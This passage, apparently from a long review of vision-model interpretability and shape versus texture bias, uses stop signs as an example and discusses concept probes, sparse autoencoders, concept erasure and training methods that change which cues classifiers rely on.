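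Read-out modules score 58% on silhouettes even with an untrained network, so much of a silhouette can be recovered from the output of random filters. When Islam and colleagues tested the modules on repainted photographs, the ordinary network's silhouette score fell to 45.7%. The network may therefore lose some of the outline when cues conflict, as well as giving it little weight.

The network trained on repainted images is a clearer example. On repainted photographs, it scored 60.3% for silhouettes but only 26.4% when the category also had to be right. The module often traced an object reasonably well but filled it with several categories. This is partly because naming an object is harder than tracing it, but a network can evidently encode an outline without connecting it to the right label.

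Islam and colleagues also removed some of the activations that the read-out module used to produce silhouettes. The ordinary network's silhouettes were better when only the activations most specific to texture were kept than when only those most specific to shape were kept. The reverse was true for the network trained on repainted images. They take this as evidence of which activations each network relies on. But the removal affected the read-out module, not the network's own label, so it shows where the information is more than whether the classifier uses it.

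### Dictionaries of features

Probes and TCAV can only find concepts that somebody has thought of. One way around this is to check which pictures make each unit respond strongly. However, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more features than it has units.

Sparse autoencoders look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ, and describes the activations z for each picture as a sum of a few of them:

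z ≈ Σ aᵢ·dᵢ

Training minimises the error of this description plus a penalty on the total size of the strengths aᵢ, so that most of them are zero for any one picture. A picture of a stop sign might be described as 3 times one direction plus 2 times another. The researcher then looks at the pictures in which each direction is strong and names that direction, perhaps "red" or "white capital letters".

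Fel shows that many methods for finding concepts are versions of this kind of dictionary learning. He used these methods to build an interactive display of the most important concepts in a ResNet for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. De Santis and colleagues call the results of sparse autoencoders in vision promising, but note that the autoencoders often fail to find concepts that matter for the task.

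A sparse autoencoder would have difficulty separating the cues in a stop sign. Suppose the octagon, the red and the word each have their own direction, at right angles to the others, and always appear together with a strength of 1. Three separate dictionary entries give a penalty of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A single entry at an equal angle to all three directions describes the same activations with a strength of √3, for a penalty of about 1.73. The penalty is therefore lower with one direction for "stop sign" than with three for its cues. Training the autoencoder on images such as Dankworth and colleagues' blue diamonds would make the single entry less useful.

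### Erasing a concept

A direction found by any of these methods may only correlate with the label. To test whether the label depends on it, researchers can remove it from the activations and run the rest of the network. If the label changes, the network needed something in what they removed to produce the original label. A probe can't show this because it reads the activations without changing them.

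In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested which concepts affect the labels given by two CNNs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and by CLIP. They got a direction for each concept by putting sentences about it through CLIP's text encoder, and used a linear map to translate between CLIP's activations and those of the CNNs. They then searched for a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when all others are removed, and for a smallest set whose removal changes the label.

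In some pictures of ships, the "harbour" direction alone was enough to keep the label, and in some pictures of deer, the "forest" direction was enough. A few short explanations of this kind covered most of the images. If the directions mean what their names suggest, the models could label these objects from their surroundings.

Searching for sets of concepts matters when cues can replace one another. The classifier in the earlier example adds up points for the octagon, the red and the word. Erasing any one cue leaves the label unchanged, but erasing any two changes it. A test of single concepts would therefore find that none is necessary. A search for sets would find that each pair is both a smallest set that preserves the label and a smallest set whose removal changes it.

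Testing every combination would take too long, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never turns a correct label into a wrong one. They report some experimental support for this assumption, but it would probably fail for a stop sign with stickers, where part of what the network has computed supports a speed limit label.

Erasing one concept can also weaken another. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0) and "octagon" is (0.6, 0.8), which overlap because the two cues usually occur together. A colourless octagon has activations (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 1 along the octagon direction. Removing the red component leaves (0, 0.8), which reduces that strength to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even though the picture contained no red. If the label then changed, a researcher might wrongly attribute the change to colour.

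### What each method can establish about a stop sign

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covering this part of the picture lowers the "stop sign" score | Which cue in that part mattered, and whether the grey patch itself did harm |
| Gradient map | Slight changes to these pixels would affect the score most | The effect of removing a whole cue |
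| Grad-CAM | The evidence lies roughly on the sign, or on the pole | Whether the classifier used the red, the word or the outline |
| Probe | The network has encoded the octagon | Whether the label depends on it |
| TCAV | A step towards "octagon" would raise the score for most stop signs | How much it would raise it, and whether the direction also includes red |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations contain a recurring pattern that nobody had to name in advance | What the pattern means, and which patterns the method missed |
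| Erasing a concept | The label changes without this information | Whether the erasure removed other cues too |

The methods are more convincing when researchers also change the picture itself. For example, they could use the mixed-up signs to find separate directions for "red" and "octagon" in a sign classifier, and erase each from its activations for ordinary photographs of stop signs. They could then turn the red to grey in the same photographs, as in the suppression tests. If erasing the red direction and greying the signs each stopped the classifier from recognising them, that would be good evidence that it relies on red. If only greying the signs did, the erased direction probably missed part of what the network had encoded about colour.

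## Whether training and architecture change the cues a model uses

Most of the networks in these experiments had a standard design and standard ImageNet training, so their dependence on texture or hidden patterns could come from the design, the training or both. If training is the cause, engineers could make a sign classifier use the octagon more by changing its training images, but if design is the cause, they would need a different kind of network.

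Researchers can separate the effects of training and architecture by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Most such studies, including recent ones, measure the result as shape bias on mixed images. That score has faults, so a rise in it is only preliminary evidence that a network uses shape more.

### Repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet causes the preference for texture, because local patterns are enough to classify most of its images. To test this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This kept the main contours of each object but replaced textures such as fur, so texture no longer predicted the label. They made their test images with a different style-transfer program so that the results wouldn't depend on a single program.

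A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary photographs. The repainting removed much of the local evidence. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches ranked the correct label in its top five for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of repainted ones, even after training on them.

The researchers also trained networks on both kinds of image and used each network as the first part of an object detector:

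| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs | Detection score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 52.3 |
| Repainted photographs | 60.2% | 51.9 |
| Both | 74.6% | 53.8 |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 76.7% | 55.2 |

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape helps a detector because the detector has to draw a box around the whole object. But the network with the 81% shape bias, which was trained only on repainted images, gave the detector no advantage. Detection improved only when the network was also trained on ordinary photographs. The detection scores are averages over all of COCO's categories, not for stop signs alone.

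Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The evidence is strong for the preference score, since the same architecture scored 22% and 81% with different training data. It is weaker for the use of whole shapes, because in the test by Wen's team, the network trained on repainted images was worse than an ordinary one at telling intact photographs from jumbled ones.

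### Crops, colours and blur

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images with conflicting cues, labelled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. The fairest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, such as an S made of Ts. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images to do so.

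Random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training, seems to explain part of the texture bias. Each time a photograph goes into the network, a program first cuts out a random part, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it to the standard size. If a stop sign filled the photograph, the smallest crops could include at most one of the octagon's eight corners, but most would include plenty of red. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four CNNs they tested, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, probably because random crops also add useful variety.

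They then altered the training images in ways that resemble ordinary changes in lighting and focus. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it:

| Change to the training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
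| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers matching the shape more than tripled, so this rise in shape bias did not come only from fewer texture matches. In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained to predict how far each picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. Most of that increase came from a fall in texture matches from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape matches rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

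An earlier study, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), also changed a network's cues through training. A network first trained on both normal and negative images favoured shape on a second dataset, and still did after further training on normal images alone.

Methods like these need to be used carefully for stop signs. Distorting colours in training would make red a less reliable cue, so a classifier would probably rely more on the outline and the word. But it would also remove information that road authorities deliberately convey through colour, and could make it harder to distinguish signs that differ mainly in colour.

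### Seeing like an infant

The largest recent change in shape bias comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. People begin life with blurred vision, weak colour perception and poor sensitivity to contrast. The researchers collected measurements of how vision develops from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match. Early images were blurred and nearly grey, and later ones were sharper and more colourful. All the tests used normal images.

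To imitate poor sensitivity to contrast, the program splits a picture into wave patterns and deletes the weakest. The threshold for deletion is

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P_max is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, t is the simulated age in months and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose the constants β and λ. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0, the program deletes every wave less than a ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest one. When C reaches 1, it deletes no waves.

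Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the developmental schedule tuned for accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy, and a version tuned for shape reached 90%, within the human range. On a smaller dataset, the balanced schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including CNNs and transformers.

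Contrast mattered more than blur. In an experiment with the balanced version, the full schedule gave a shape bias of 85%, compared with 73% for contrast alone and 41% for blur alone. The researchers explain that strong waves mostly carry an object's structure, while weak ones mostly carry its texture. Showing the stages in random order produced less shape bias than showing them in order of age, so the benefit does not come only from the variety of the images.

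On a stop sign, the white letters and border contrast strongly with the red, so they would probably survive the contrast filter better than dirt or faint reflections would.

### Training against hidden patterns

Adversarial training greatly reduces a network's dependence on hidden patterns. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The baseline network labelled 76.2% of ordinary images correctly, but only 18.4% after an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.5 on a 0-to-255 scale. One adversarially trained network scored 70.4% on ordinary images and 64.4% after the attack.

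The adversarially trained networks could also recognise almost nothing from the highest frequencies alone. Training can therefore reduce a ResNet-50's dependence on fragile patterns, although some accuracy on ordinary images is lost. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) gives that loss as a reason not to use adversarial training where attacks on the model are unlikely.

The evidence that adversarially trained networks use shape depends on the test. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that these networks preferred shape and did better than standard networks on repainted images and silhouettes. In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a baseline. Shape preference was much higher on the mixed images but did not change significantly on their own newer test.

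Results on sketches agree with those from the newer test. Gavrikov and Keuper found that the adversarially trained network with the 64.4% score recognised 23.7% of hand-drawn sketches, compared with 24.1% for the baseline. A classifier that no longer uses fragile patterns could rely on a stop sign's red face just as easily as on its octagonal shape.

### Is convolution to blame?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that CNNs' texture bias comes from their design. Each convolution covers a small patch, which favours local detail, and pooling discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. On this view, training on new images can change a network's answers without changing how it works, and the bias returns when conditions change. Kayyam therefore calls for other designs, such as networks with feedback connections.

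The supporting experiment used pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could use either cue. Kayyam then swapped the patterns, and the networks classified the pictures by pattern instead of shape. They also did better on pictures with only the pattern than on pictures with only the shape.

This is weak evidence that convolution makes models favour pattern over shape, because Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a simple network with no convolution or pooling, and both did better with the pattern alone than with the shape alone. The stripes and dots may have been easier to learn than the outlines. A circle covers 79% of the square around it, so in a small picture the two shapes differ only near the corners. In the pattern-only test, the pattern also filled the whole picture, which removed the outline but made the pattern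 much larger than in training.

A fourth network, a CNN in which fewer units were active at once, is better evidence that design affects which cues a model uses. It used shape more than the ordinary CNN did, although both were trained on the same images with the same penalty. But it did not show this advantage on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Kayyam presents the sparse network as a proof of principle rather than a solution.

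Earlier results on design are mixed. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that replaced every convolution with self-attention, so convolution was not necessary for a strong texture bias. The self-attention covered only small neighbourhoods, so this result is weak evidence about transformers that combine distant patches. They also tested three networks modelled on the primate visual system. One with feedback-like connections had a shape bias of 36.7%, while the other two had 14.9% and 20.3%, which slightly supports Kayyam's proposal.

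Pooling may do more than convolution to limit a network's use of shape. Hermann and colleagues used probes to read the shape in mixed images from ResNet-50's activations. Just before the final pooling step, the probes were right 66.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. They were less accurate after that step, so some information about shape was present but became harder to use.

Even so, Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the usual convolutions and pooling, and one reached a shape bias of 90%. Kayyam could reply that training had changed only the models' answers. Testing this requires pictures unlike both the training images and the usual mixed images.

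### Hidden shapes and coloured words

Lu and colleagues ran such a test with 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene together form one of 16 larger shapes. People recognise these shapes easily. The table gives the share of answers that named the shape:

| Model | Named the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 14.3% |
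| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50, developmental training tuned for accuracy | 16.4% |
| Large vision transformer | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, developmental training tuned for shape | 36.2% |

The last result is the best answer to Kayyam, because changing only the training quadrupled an ordinary CNN's score on an unfamiliar kind of picture. But the version that kept its accuracy did little better than CLIP, and even the best network missed the shape in almost two thirds of the pictures. The network trained on repainted photographs did poorly despite its high shape bias, so Lu and colleagues warned against relying on shape bias alone.

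Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are multimodal models that take both images and text, did poorly even though the researchers had told them to look for a shape. All three date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

More training images don't necessarily increase shape bias either. Gavrikov and Keuper found that a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images had a shape bias of 21%, the same as their baseline. The large transformers that favoured shape in Kim and colleagues' newer test didn't all do so on the mixed images. All three versions of DINOv2 showed a significant preference for shape on those images too, but only one of the three versions of OpenCLIP did.

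A stop sign has both a printed word and a distinctive colour, but none of these tests sets the two kinds of cue against each other. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) did this with the Stroop test from psychology, in which the name of a colour appears in ink of the same or a different colour. The word had more influence than the ink colour across the models in the study, including some that match images with text and some that generate answers. The word also stood out more than the ink colour in CLIP's internal representation.

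A multimodal model might therefore give the word STOP more weight than the red background. The detectors trained on COCO differed, since they still found most of the generated signs when the prompt changed the word. But the Stroop images contain no octagon, and a model can favour the word when it conflicts with the colour without needing the word to recognise an ordinary sign. A more direct test would show multimodal models blue octagons reading STOP and red ones reading something else.

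### Does more shape mean more robustness?

The practical case for shape bias is that noise, rain and snow damage fine texture more than outlines. Geirhos and colleagues found some support for this. Training a network on both ordinary and repainted photographs reduced its corruption error, a standard measure of mistakes on damaged images, from 76.7 to 69.3, and helped with 13 of the 15 kinds of damage. A network trained only on repainted images also coped better with almost every distortion they tried than one trained on ordinary photographs, but did worse with blur.

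Repainting makes the training images more varied and texture less useful, so either change could explain the improvement. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated the two by first training networks on pictures of edges, which also raised shape bias but didn't consistently make the networks more robust. Repainting therefore probably helps mainly by adding variety, with the higher shape bias largely a by-product.

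The more recent *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. For a camera on a car, noise in dark images is a more likely problem than a change of style, such as an oil-painting effect.

Gavrikov and Keuper ran the broadest check, on 48 networks. Shape bias did not predict performance across all their tests, and networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias was related only to how well they recognised objects in drawings, paintings and similar pictures, and this relationship was moderate. The adversarially trained networks did best on those pictures and under attack when their shape bias was around 50%.

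Kim and colleagues think the mixed images are partly responsible for such results. On those images, the more accurate networks were biased towards texture when only the training varied, but towards shape when only the design varied. In the newer test, a stronger shape bias went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The more accurate ResNet-50s also tended to be better at recognising each cue separately. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) had similarly found by experiment that networks biased towards either cue lost accuracy, while training on mixed images labelled with both shape and texture improved accuracy and robustness.

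Developmental training also made networks more robust. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under one strong attack and roughly doubled on images with severe noise or bad weather. These gains don't show that shape bias made the networks more robust, because the training itself included blurred and low-contrast pictures. Training with the contrast changes alone increased both shape bias and robustness, so the two could be separate effects of the same images.

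### A test on traffic signs

Researchers have trained sign classifiers to resist attacks or to stop using a planted shortcut, but only one study seems to have used traffic signs to test a method meant to increase the use of shape. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed how a CNN pools its responses. An ordinary 3-by-3 pooling step takes the largest of nine neighbouring values. With a dilation of 2, it still compares nine values but skips every other value in each direction, so it covers a 5-by-5 area. The researchers made this change to a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer.

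They compared it with the unmodified network and with an existing network whose convolutions were spread out in a similar way. They also scored each dataset by smoothing away fine detail in the brightness of every image and measuring how similar the result was to the original. A score of 1 means smoothing changed nothing, which they take as a sign that shape dominates.

| Dataset | Smoothing score | Ordinary network | Wider convolutions | Wider pooling |
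|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

Both changes helped slightly with traffic signs and did a lot of harm with dog breeds, as one would expect if recognising signs depends more on shape. But the set contained only 953 sign images, so the 1.7-percentage-point improvement from wider pooling amounts to about 16 images, and Sawada and colleagues give no margin of error. They recommend wider pooling for datasets that score above 0.8, but of the four such datasets in their table, it helped with two and hurt with two.

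The experiment also measured accuracy without testing which cues produced it. A network that combines information over a wider area might recognise the symbol on a sign better without relying more on the sign's outline. The smoothing score ignores colour, so it can't show how useful red is for recognising the signs.

The methods with the largest effects on shape bias remain untested on stop signs. Repainting the training images would be risky because it changes colours as well as surface patterns and could blur or break up small letters. Training only on repainted signs would strongly push a classifier towards using the octagon, but the classifier might never learn that stop signs are red.
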